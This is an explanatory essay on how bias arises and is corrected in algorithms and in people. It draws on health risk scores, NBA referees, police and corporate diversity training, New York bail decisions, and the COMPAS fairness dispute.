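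The definition also covers non-automated tools, such as the flowcharts that staff use to decide which patients to treat first, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A hospital therefore has the same obligation whether a computer or a nurse applies a biased rule.

Health organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce these requirements. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cites changing policy priorities, a large reorganisation of the department and the removal of several online compliance resources. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The HHS notice listing those parts (Federal Register,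 2026) does not include the section on decision tools, and it confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

These duties fall on the organisations that use a tool, and a hospital may not know what its score predicts. Obermeyer asked Congress to address this by having developers state plainly what their scores predict, so that nobody could sell a prediction of cost as a measure of "health needs", and by having the scores tested independently on new data. He has some interest in the second proposal because he co-founded a company that runs such tests, though it offers them free. Both proposals would let a buyer check a score without seeing the vendor's code.

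### Administrators and doctors

People chose cost as the target, and they did so at more than one organisation. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost, and that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar scores. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private plans more for sicker members. According to the Department of Justice, Medicare gives each category of illness a weight that correlates with the predicted cost of treatment.

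Predicted cost is a sensible basis for paying insurers, because they cover patients' bills. Using it to measure how much care a person needs introduces bias. An administrator who offered help to the patients with the highest bills last year would make the same mistake without any machine learning.

Doctors could recommend patients above the 55th percentile for enrolment, which gave them a chance to correct the score, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9 percent. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so these figures don't isolate doctors' judgment. Even so, they give little support to the common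 assurance that a human's final decision is a safeguard.

The study doesn't show whether the score was more biased than the people it replaced, because it has no data on how the hospital would have chosen patients without the score. A nurse who knew the patients might have noticed that someone with small bills had uncontrolled diabetes, but she might also have favoured the patients who came in most often and asked for help.

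Doctors' measures can have the same fault. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan describes research on knee arthritis. Disadvantaged patients report more pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade, which can suggest that the extra pain has a cause outside the knee. Researchers trained a model to use the X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of the clinical grade, and its predictions accounted for much of the difference. The X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grading missed, and a model trained to copy the grades would have missed them too.

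### Benjamin's reply

Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, responded to the study in the same issue of *Science* with *Assessing risk, automating racism*. She praised it for showing how a seemingly harmless choice of what to predict could endanger lives, but objected to how it described the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduced their use of care, and had mentioned communication, trust and bias. Benjamin thought this wording hid who was responsible. She wrote that Black patients do not cost less "so much as they are valued less", and that if they mistrust doctors, it is because medicine has not been trustworthy.

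She also warned that attention to biased algorithms could distract from the discrimination around them. If institutions valued Black people more, she argued, Black patients' care would not cost less and the tool might work similarly for everyone. In the invented example, if care in group B also cost $2,000 per condition, everyone would qualify at four conditions under the $8,000 threshold, even with a tool that still predicted cost.

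*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of the model alone would probably show that cost was important, but would not reveal the unequal access to care that made costs differ. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus warn that where ethnicity influences nearly every piece of data, an algorithmic solution can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

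Benjamin is right that a new target leaves the $1,801 gap in place, at least at first. Most patients never enter a care management programme, so a better score doesn't help them. But the programme provides nurses and appointments, which are part of what underserved patients lack, so choosing its members by need should narrow the gap a little. Health systems can do this and also work on access directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. The patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care, which suggests that part of the gap depends on how clinics treat their patients and which staff they hire.

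## NBA referees and police officers: attempts to correct people

Mullainathan's argument depends on people being hard to change as well as algorithms being easy to change. Research on training mostly supports the claim about people. But referees in the NBA, North America's main professional basketball league, appear to have lost a racial bias soon after newspapers reported it.

Three referees officiate each NBA game and call a foul when a player makes illegal contact with an opponent. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) found that players were called for more fouls when the crew was of another race than when it was of their own. The data came from published box scores for the 1991 to 2002 seasons, which list each player's minutes and fouls and name the referees.

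A simple count of fouls would not reveal bias. White players get more fouls than Black players whoever is refereeing, probably because they tend to play different roles, and some referees are stricter than others. So the researchers asked whether the gap between Black and white players changed with the make-up of the crew. In simplified form, their model is

fouls per 48 minutes = β × (Black player × share of white referees) + player effect + referee effects + other controls

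The player effect accounts for how often that player fouls in general, and the referee effects account for strictness. β measures how much the Black–white gap changes between a crew with no white referees and an all-white one. Without racial bias, β should be close to zero.

*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, a follow-up study by Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), gives raw foul rates for the 2003 to 2006 seasons. Crews with no white referees called 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes on white players and 4.40 on Black players, a gap of 0.73. All-white crews called 4.67 and 4.23, a gap of 0.44. White players therefore did better relative to Black players, by 0.29 fouls per 48 minutes, when all the referees were white.

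In the original data β was 0.182, about 4 percent of the average foul rate. A player who played every minute would pick up one extra foul every five or six games. Price and Wolfers calculated that this was enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games, but they could not tell whether the bias came from white referees, Black referees or both.

### After the press coverage

The New York Times covered the study on its front page in May 2007, and the league's commissioner and several star players commented on it. Pope and colleagues treated the publicity as a natural experiment. They ran the same test on four seasons between the original data and the coverage, and on the four seasons after the coverage.

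| Seasons (by starting year) | Player-game records | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of another race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 259,014 | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 | 93,626 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 | 94,682 | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias was slightly larger in the 2003 to 2006 data than before. A fluke would probably have vanished in new data, and a bias that was already fading would have shrunk.

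The estimated bias in the later seasons is almost exactly zero, but the estimate is imprecise, so the bias may not have disappeared. A bias of up to about 0.18, roughly the size of the original one, is within two standard errors. The fall between the two periods is significant only at the 10 percent level. A separate test on year-by-year estimates did find a break in 2007, but there was no comparison league where nobody had heard the news.

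Pope and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the fall in bias. The league could have removed its most biased referees, but the eleven regulars who left or worked fewer games had been no more biased than their colleagues, and the twelve newcomers were no less biased. More racially mixed crews could also have reduced the bias, since most of it had originally come from crews of a single race. The share of mixed crews rose a little just before the coverage but drifted down afterwards. League administrators said by phone that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives.

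That phone call is the weakest part of the case, because a league accused of racial bias might not want to say it had acted on the accusation. Referees may also have been more careful after July 2007 simply because news broke that month that the FBI was investigating an NBA referee, Tim Donaghy, over betting on games. In 2014 the researchers thought individual referees had most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, as later published in Management Science, leaves open whether that happened, or whether players adapted or referees responded to pressure from the league.

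The NBA was already reviewing its referees' calls before 2007, and this had not removed the bias. Someone watching a replay can judge whether a call was right, but many contacts could reasonably be called either way, and a 4 percent bias in those calls can't be seen in any single one. It shows up only when someone adds up thousands of games by the race of the crew. Monitoring still mattered, because referees knew that others would check their work, and because the league published records that let outsiders measure the bias and then measure it again.

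### A day of training for New York's police

Police departments have usually tried to reduce bias through training. In February 2018 the New York Police Department (NYPD) began giving its 36,000 officers a one-day course on implicit bias. It covered how people can act on stereotypes they consciously reject, and strategies for managing this.

Worden, McLean and colleagues (2020), in *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD*, evaluated the course using a stepped-wedge design. The department grouped its patrol commands into clusters and trained the clusters in random order between May 2018 and April 2019. Officers still waiting for the course served as a comparison for those who had taken it, and everyone eventually took it.

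Officers learned a modest amount from the course. They filled in a survey before it on some days and after it on others. Of those surveyed before the course, 32.9 percent agreed that stereotypes could influence their interactions without their awareness, compared with 54.7 percent of those surveyed afterwards. In a follow-up two to thirteen months later, 42 percent said they had not tried to apply the training in the past month, while 27 percent said they had done so frequently.

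*Implicit Bias Training for Police*, a peer-reviewed analysis by Worden, Najdowski and colleagues (2024), used enforcement records for 14,471 officers. It estimated how training affected the likelihood that a person an officer stopped, frisked, searched, arrested, summonsed or used force on was Black or Hispanic rather than white. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant, and it made no difference whether officers were especially motivated to act without prejudice.

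This is a large randomised trial with real behaviour as its outcome, which is rare in research on training. Worden and colleagues stress that it does not prove the course had no effect, because everything else that influences an arrest could easily hide a small one. They add that no scientific evidence directly links officers' implicit bias to disparities in enforcement. If the disparities came from where the department sent its patrols, for example, even a perfect course on unconscious stereotypes would not reduce them. The NYPD had to guess at the cause and train for it, whereas Obermeyer's team could change the target of a health score and see the bias fall.

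The measure used for police was also cruder than the one for basketball, where the same player meets many different crews. Police records describe the people officers stopped but not the similar people they let pass, so a shift in the racial mix of stops need not mean fairer treatment. Mello, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity training and employee behavior*, found that after early-career highway patrol officers in Texas took a mandatory diversity course, the share of their stops that involved white drivers rose by about 1.5 percentage points because they stopped additional white drivers. They also searched and arrested a smaller share of the white drivers they stopped, which suggests that some of the extra stops had little point. The figures looked more equal, but the extra stops did not help Black drivers whom officers would have stopped anyway.

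Other evidence on police training is mixed but mostly discouraging. Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek studied another day-long course for US police and concluded, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Diversity Training*, that such training as currently practised is unlikely to change what police do. Washington State University's *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvement in WSU-led study* describes a controlled study in a single department, where trained officers behaved somewhat better, particularly towards homeless people, and drew half as many discrimination complaints as untrained officers. Complaints are a useful measure because they come from the public, but one small study can't outweigh the New York trial.

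### Training in companies and laboratories

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, ran a field experiment at a large global company. Of 10,983 salaried staff invited to an hour-long online course, 3,016 in 63 countries started it. The researchers randomly assigned them to either training on stereotypes or a similar-looking course on active listening. They measured behaviour through company schemes that had no visible connection to the training, so that staff would not adjust their behaviour for the researchers.

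Attitudes towards women improved by about 0.15 standard deviations on the main scale, although people answered at the end of the course, when they knew what it was meant to teach. Behaviour mostly stayed the same. Overall, trained employees did not choose more women for informal mentoring, nominate more women for recognition, or become keener to take a call from a new female recruit than from a male one.

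The clearest change was among women in the United States. For every five who took the training, one additional woman was invited to a mentoring coffee, largely because trained women were approaching senior colleagues for advice. That may well have helped them, but it is not a reduction in anyone's bias against them. The participants had also volunteered, so the staff most resistant to the course were probably not among them.

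Reviews of the wider research give similar results. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) combined 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found an average effect of *d* = 0.357, where *d* is the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards Black people, this would move a typical person from 40 to about 48, almost to neutral.

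That average is probably too high. In the fifth of studies with the fewest participants, *d* was 0.61. In the fifth with the most, it was 0.19, an effect that would move the same person only to 44. Small studies' results vary more by chance, so if journals prefer striking results, the small studies they publish will be those that happened to find large effects. Paluck and colleagues extended the trend among laboratory experiments to a study of unlimited size and predicted an effect close to zero.

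Only 7 percent of the outcomes in the review were behaviour. Six of the experiments tested diversity training, and the two largest of these, one of them Chang's, had an average effect of 0.07. This is very little evidence given how much employers spend on such courses.

Implicit-bias training rests on the theory that changing people's automatic associations will change what they do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) examined this theory using 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Implicit measures usually come from timed tasks, such as how quickly someone sorts words into categories. The studies could shift these measures, though often only weakly, but changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and the shifts in the implicit measures did not explain them. Most of the studies used a single brief session, so they provide little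 evidence about longer programmes, but they are relevant to New York's training, which was also a single brief session.

Contact between groups is an older idea for reducing bias. Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered*, estimates its effect at about one-twentieth of a standard deviation in pre-registered studies, where researchers commit to their main outcomes in advance. Contact improves people's feelings about the individuals they have met more than their feelings about the group as a whole. NBA referees were biased even after years of working alongside players of other races.

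*Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial, at a global telecommunications and engineering firm, that did change decisions. The researchers thought ordinary courses fail because they are generic and take place long before any important decision, so they designed training around hiring itself. The training led the firm to shortlist more women and more applicants from other countries, and to hire more applicants from other countries. The researchers call this a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that training can change hiring, but you would also need to know how well qualified the applicants were to tell whether it removed a bias.

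### When people seem to correct themselves

New York's police officers and the NBA's referees both learned about racial bias, so awareness alone can't explain why only the referees seem to have changed. One difference is that the police were told that people in general have unconscious biases, while the referees read that their own profession was making a particular mistake, at a known rate, in a task they performed every working night. It is easy to accept the general claim and think it applies mostly to other people. Anyone with the box scores could check whether the referees were still making their mistake.

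Referees also make the same kind of decision over and over, with quick feedback from replays, and their mistakes can damage their careers. Evidence from baseball suggests that umpires can avoid racial bias when a mistake would matter more. Daniel Hamermesh and others studied umpires' calls on whether a pitch was a strike. According to BYU, the university where Price works, they found a racial bias affecting about one pitch in 200, but none on pitches that could end a batter's turn.

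Lai's advice to police departments in Route Fifty's *Bias Trainings for Police Don't Change Behavior* (2023) fits this pattern. He recommends that managers reinforce the lessons and that departments consider them when assessing job performance. Yet the NYPD already had some of this. It was under court-ordered reforms with an outside monitor, and a quarter of its sergeants said they had intervened with an officer over possible bias. Scrutiny without a good measure of error may not be enough, or individual bias may have been a smaller part of the problem than the training's designers assumed. The explanation for the referees is still a guess, because it rests on one apparent success with no control group. Pope and colleagues could not say whether telling the referees privately would have worked as well as the publicity did.

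An institution can also change its rules without trying to change how its employees think. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, a review of research on policing, considers training unlikely to succeed and suggests limiting officers' discretion instead. Rule changes like this one, or medical schools' decision to take applicants' backgrounds into account, are closer to editing a program. However, managers still have to make sure that staff follow the new rule, whereas a program would follow it automatically.

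So Mullainathan's contrast is partly about measurement. The NBA's correction has been better confirmed in use than the health score's, because outsiders checked four seasons of real games, while nobody has published evidence that the repaired score reached patients. The NBA did no better at undoing harm, since the results of the affected games stand.

Few institutions could copy the NBA, though. It keeps exceptionally good records, and the bias was still hard to detect. With data from a single season, the standard error would have been roughly 0.19, too large to distinguish a bias of 0.23 from none. A firm that makes a few dozen hires a year could not measure a bias that small. Employers rarely face such a test, and they continue to discriminate. Courts come closer to the NBA's volume of data, because judges decide thousands of similar cases on the record. But researchers can see only what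 happened to the defendants a judge released, not what those the judge detained would have done if released.

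## Bail decisions: judges and risk scores compared

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set bail, a sum the defendant must put up to get out and loses by not coming back. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. In most states, judges have to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. New York law limits them to considering the risk of missing court. Judges are not meant to weigh guilt or punishment at this stage.

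Bail hearings in New York City usually last a few minutes and take place over a video link, according to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022). The judge sees the charge, the defendant's record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist from a local nonprofit. The city's judges therefore already had a simple risk score when researchers began asking whether machine learning could do better.

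Bail is a good place to compare people with algorithms because the judge's task is so narrow. The comparison is difficult because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to every hearing, which is known as the selective labels problem. This missing information can distort an algorithm's predictions as well as a researcher's conclusions. Suppose judges release young defendants only when their parents turn up in court, and those defendants behave well. A program trained on the records, which do not mention parents, would predict that young defendants in general are safe to release.

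### An algorithm tested on New York's records

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They relied on the fact that New York cases reach judges more or less by chance, and that some judges there are much more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and researchers treat the riskiest ten as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. Nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, because the records show what all 90 did after their release. But the method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, not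 releasing someone whom that judge jailed.

The algorithm beat the stricter judges on this test. The researchers then simulated using it for the whole city and found that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, in line with New York's law. The citywide figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, an assumption that the comparison of lenient and strict judges avoids. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that the records don't show, the true gains are smaller.

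Much of the gain came from very risky defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants the algorithm ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues also reported that the city could have had these gains while reducing racial disparities, but this required adding a rule about race to the algorithm. If defendants had been jailed based on predicted risk alone, minority defendants would have made up about the same share of those jailed as they did under the judges. When the researchers added a rule such as equal release rates for each group, the disparity fell and most of the reduction in crime remained.

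Judges who appear to make mistakes might also be pursuing some other aim, such as keeping teenagers out of jail. Ashesh Rambachan tried to account for this by testing whether any consistent set of aims, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions. For at least 20 percent of New York City judges, none could, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, but this finding doesn't establish that judges in general predict badly. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) attribute such mistakes to the difficulty everyone has in thinking about probabilities, which experience as a judge doesn't remove.

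### How much of the racial gap comes from judges

Arnold and colleagues used the same features of New York's courts to measure discrimination. They studied 595,186 cases that 268 judges decided from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Among cases heard in the same court at the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

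That gap could arise without any discrimination by the judge. Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, of whom 30 and 40 respectively would miss court or be rearrested if released. She treats equally risky defendants the same regardless of race, releasing 90 percent of those who would do neither and 50 percent of the rest. She would then release 78 white defendants and 74 Black defendants, a gap of four percentage points.

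Adjusting for criminal records and charges reduced New York's gap to 5.2 points. But if police arrest Black people more readily, a longer record may be part of the unfairness, and adjusting for it hides that part. Researchers can't run a paired audit either, because they can't send fictitious defendants to a bail hearing.

So Arnold and colleagues compared release rates for white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning what they would have done if released. Their measure of disparate impact is

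disparate impact = (1 − m) × (gap among those who would behave) + m × (gap among those who would not)

where m is the share of all defendants who would misbehave and each gap is the white release rate minus the Black one. For the imaginary judge both gaps are zero.

Nobody can observe how the people held in jail would have behaved if released, but the calculation needs only one missing number for each group, the share of defendants who would misbehave if all were released. The imaginary judge released 20 Black defendants who went on to misbehave. If 40 of the 100 Black defendants would have misbehaved when released, she released half of those 40. Researchers can estimate the 40 from the results of lenient judges. If judges who release 80 percent of Black defendants see 30 percent of those defendants misbehave, and judges who release 90 percent see 35 percent misbehave, then a judge who released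 everyone would presumably see about 40 percent misbehave.

By this method, disparate impact accounted for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 percent, which was the most conservative of their estimates. They found some disparate impact in the decisions of 87 percent of judges. It was greater among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants, and smaller among new appointees.

The weak point is the extrapolation, since no judge releases everyone and the line might bend near the end, though the result held up when the researchers drew the line in other ways. A judge who predicted risk accurately and applied the same risk threshold to everyone could still show disparate impact if she relied on information that was more common among Black defendants. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for treating individuals differently because of accurate beliefs about their groups.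 Arnold and colleagues found evidence of this and also of racial bias in the narrower sense of prejudice or false stereotypes. Counting both makes sense because bail judges are not allowed to discriminate by race even where race is informative, but it means that the 4.2 points do not measure prejudice alone.

The same economists, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, then applied the test to algorithms in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020). They trained a machine learning model on New York data without using race as an input. When set to release 73 percent of defendants, as the city's judges did, the model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk tool, produced a gap about as large.

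On this measure, the race-blind algorithm was roughly twice as bad as the judges. This is consistent with the bail simulation, where racial disparities shrank because of an explicit rule about race. Without such a rule, an accurate algorithm may well detain people more efficiently but less equally than judges do.

Arnold and colleagues simulated correcting judges' bail decisions with race-specific release quotas. Quotas for only the most discriminatory judges cut disparate impact by 36 percent, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. The equivalent for an algorithm is a different risk-score cut-off for each racial group. Both face the same legal obstacle as using race in college admissions.

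### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about algorithmic bias concerns COMPAS, a commercial score made by the company Northpointe that courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black people, and explained its analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later arrests. They never saw the code that produced the scores. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. "Reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

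| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

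Northpointe pointed to the third row. A flag meant about the same thing for either race, so a judge who relied on it would not be misled about Black defendants. Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel re-analysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the criminal justice institute where Bechtel worked. ProPublica answered that this was the point of view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that the scores looked very different to the people wrongly classed as future criminals.

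Critics also said the cut-off of 4 was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) showed that raising it to 7 still leaves a large imbalance in the errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected a more serious mistake. ProPublica had followed some people for less than two years and kept them in the data only if they had reoffended. The correction lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive rates hardly changed, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore held, though its figures for how often flagged people reoffended were too high.

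The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) tested a different, purpose-built tool on 175,000 New York City defendants and, as with COMPAS, found more false positives among Black defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 will reoffend, and that a risk score misses 30 percent of them and correctly flags the other 350. If 70 percent of everyone flagged will reoffend, the score must flag 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in the group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 150/500, or 30 percent.

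In another group of 1,000 people, only 300 will reoffend. An equally good score again misses 30 percent of them, so it correctly flags 210. For 70 percent of its flags to be right, it must flag 300 people, 90 of them wrongly. Those 90 are only about 13 percent of the 700 people who will not reoffend.

The general version needs three quantities. The base rate is p. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, also known as precision. The *false negative rate*, or FNR, is the share of reoffenders the score misses. In a group of N people, the correct flags number N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

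FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have different base rates and a flag is equally reliable in both, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate unless prediction is perfect. Northpointe had tested for equal reliability and ProPublica for equal error rates, so no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both.

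For Black defendants in Broward, the formula gives a false positive rate of 45 percent, which matches their actual rate. If their PPV and miss rate stayed the same but their base rate were 39 percent, as it was for white defendants, their false positive rate would drop to about 27 percent. White defendants' actual rate was 23 percent. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if the score had the same PPV and miss rate for both groups.

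The false positive rates in the invented example could be made equal by raising the second group's rate to 30 percent without changing its miss rate, but that would mean flagging 210 people who would not reoffend along with the 210 who would. A flag would then be right 70 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, so a judge would have good reason to take it less seriously in the second group. Lowering the first group's rate instead would mean missing more of its reoffenders or finding a more accurate score.

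Greater accuracy narrows the gap in false positive rates more than people sometimes admit. With a PPV of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, the same two base rates give false positive rates of 10 and about 4 percent, a gap of six points instead of 17. COMPAS is far less accurate than this. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender higher about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

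The same algebra applies to a judge if "flagged" is replaced with "jailed". If 70 percent of the people she jails would have offended, in both groups, and she releases 30 percent of would-be offenders in both, then she jails 30 percent of the harmless people in one group and 13 percent in the other. She can't avoid the conflict by using her own judgment, and it exists even if she has never heard of it. Reporters could put the figures for COMPAS in a table and start an argument, but nobody can make that table for an individual judge without first estimating what the people in jail would have done if released.

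In the New York results, Arnold and colleagues average two gaps in error rates, the kind of disparity ProPublica focused on. The identity implies that a judge or program whose flags are equally reliable across groups will usually look discriminatory on this measure when base rates differ.

ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher COMPAS score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later behaviour. The comparison left out the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. The evidence of a fault is clearer for women. Among people rated high risk, 61.2 percent of men reoffended but only 47.5 percent of women did, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women that might have corrected this, but Broward County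 wasn't using it.

### Predicting from an unequal past

The identity takes base rates as given, but Sandra Mayson, a law professor, thinks they are the real problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, she compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If arrests were more common among Black people in the past data, any sound method will predict that they will be more common in future. An algorithm reflects this past precisely, while a judge working from memory and anecdote gives a cloudy reflection. She argues that going back to judges does not remove the inequality and just makes it harder to see.

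She therefore rejects the usual remedies. Deleting inputs that correlate with race makes the prediction worse without making the past more equal. Forcing equal outputs means ranking people within racial groups instead of by risk. She would have courts respond to high risk scores with support instead of restraint where they can, for example by helping someone get to a hearing instead of jailing them in case they don't. Being flagged would then be a benefit, as it was in the care management programmes.

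This seems right for many bail decisions, particularly those about missed court dates. It helps less with the small number of defendants who are dangerous, because someone still has to decide whom to detain and on what evidence.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that biased judges need not produce a biased algorithm. In its example, prejudiced judges release Black defendants only if they are exceptionally safe, so the Black defendants who are released behave unusually well. A model trained on them will rate Black defendants as low risk, and the judges' prejudice will end up favouring Black defendants.

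That can happen only if the model is trained on what defendants did, rather than on what human selectors decided, as the St George's program was. Even then, the effect may be too small to outweigh other factors. In New York, released Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than released white defendants to miss court or get rearrested, so a model trained on these cases would not predict lower risk for Black defendants, but it might underestimate the difference.

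The argument also depends on an accurate record of what defendants did, and arrests don't provide one. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods sell drugs. Police catch half the sellers in one and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10 and 5 percent. Like the health score, a model trained on arrests predicts a biased proxy, so it will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. It will also pass a calibration test, because the auditors will be checking it against arrests too.

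Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on rearrests, so this objection applies to ProPublica's figures as much as to Northpointe's. Some of the people in the table who "did not reoffend" presumably did but were not caught. Nobody knows how much this distorts the comparison because, as Mayson notes, true offending rates are generally unknown. She concludes that if courts care about serious crime but have no fair data on it, they have no basis for predicting it, and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easy to count.

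*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes models that predict convictions rather than arrests, on the grounds that a conviction requires much stronger evidence than a police officer's suspicion. This removes wrongful arrests from the data but misses crimes that never reach a verdict. It does little about uneven patrols, because people whom the police never catch are not convicted either. Missed court dates are probably the common prediction target least affected by policing, since the court itself records them. That makes the New York bail simulation less vulnerable to this objection than COMPAS, although past arrests may still enter through a defendant's record.

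### What judges do with a score

Almost all the comparisons so far are between a judge and an algorithm, but in practice courts give the score to the judge, who can ignore it.

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests did not fall. Once she allowed for trends that already differed between regions, the policy had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

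Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studies the same reform, focusing on when judges departed from the recommendation. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without money bail. Judges were more likely to override that default and require money bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. This result is compatible with Stevenson's, because Albright measured the first bail decision and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. Albright's result shows that a lenient recommendation can widen a racial gap if judges follow it more often for white defendants.

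Any audit of such a system therefore has to separate the gap due to the score from the gap due to judges overruling it. Suppose a score recommends release for 80 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants. Judges overrule it and jail 8 of those 80 and 14 of those 70, leaving 72 white and 56 Black defendants free. The final gap is 16 points, of which 10 come from the score and 6 from the overrides. The vendor could work only on the 10 points from the score. A newspaper that looked only at who went to jail would probably attribute all 16 to the algorithm.

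A judge who overrides a score isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the judge may know something the score leaves out or may give weight to things other than risk. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia and found that judges repeatedly gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. These decisions look poor as predictions because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken some of this mercy for bad prediction, and the same caution applies to the New York simulation.

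Randomised trials are the best way to find out what a score adds. The most thoroughly analysed trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. In a randomly chosen set of cases, judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score meant to help them avoid unnecessary detention without endangering the public. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that providing the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour, and no significant effect on racial differences. In a further analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judges made.

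This evidence qualifies the New York simulation but does not refute it. The PSA is a simple points system, much cruder than the machine learning model tested on New York's records, and the evidence comes from one county, so it covers few judges. It does show that a finding that an algorithm beats a judge applies to the particular algorithm tested.

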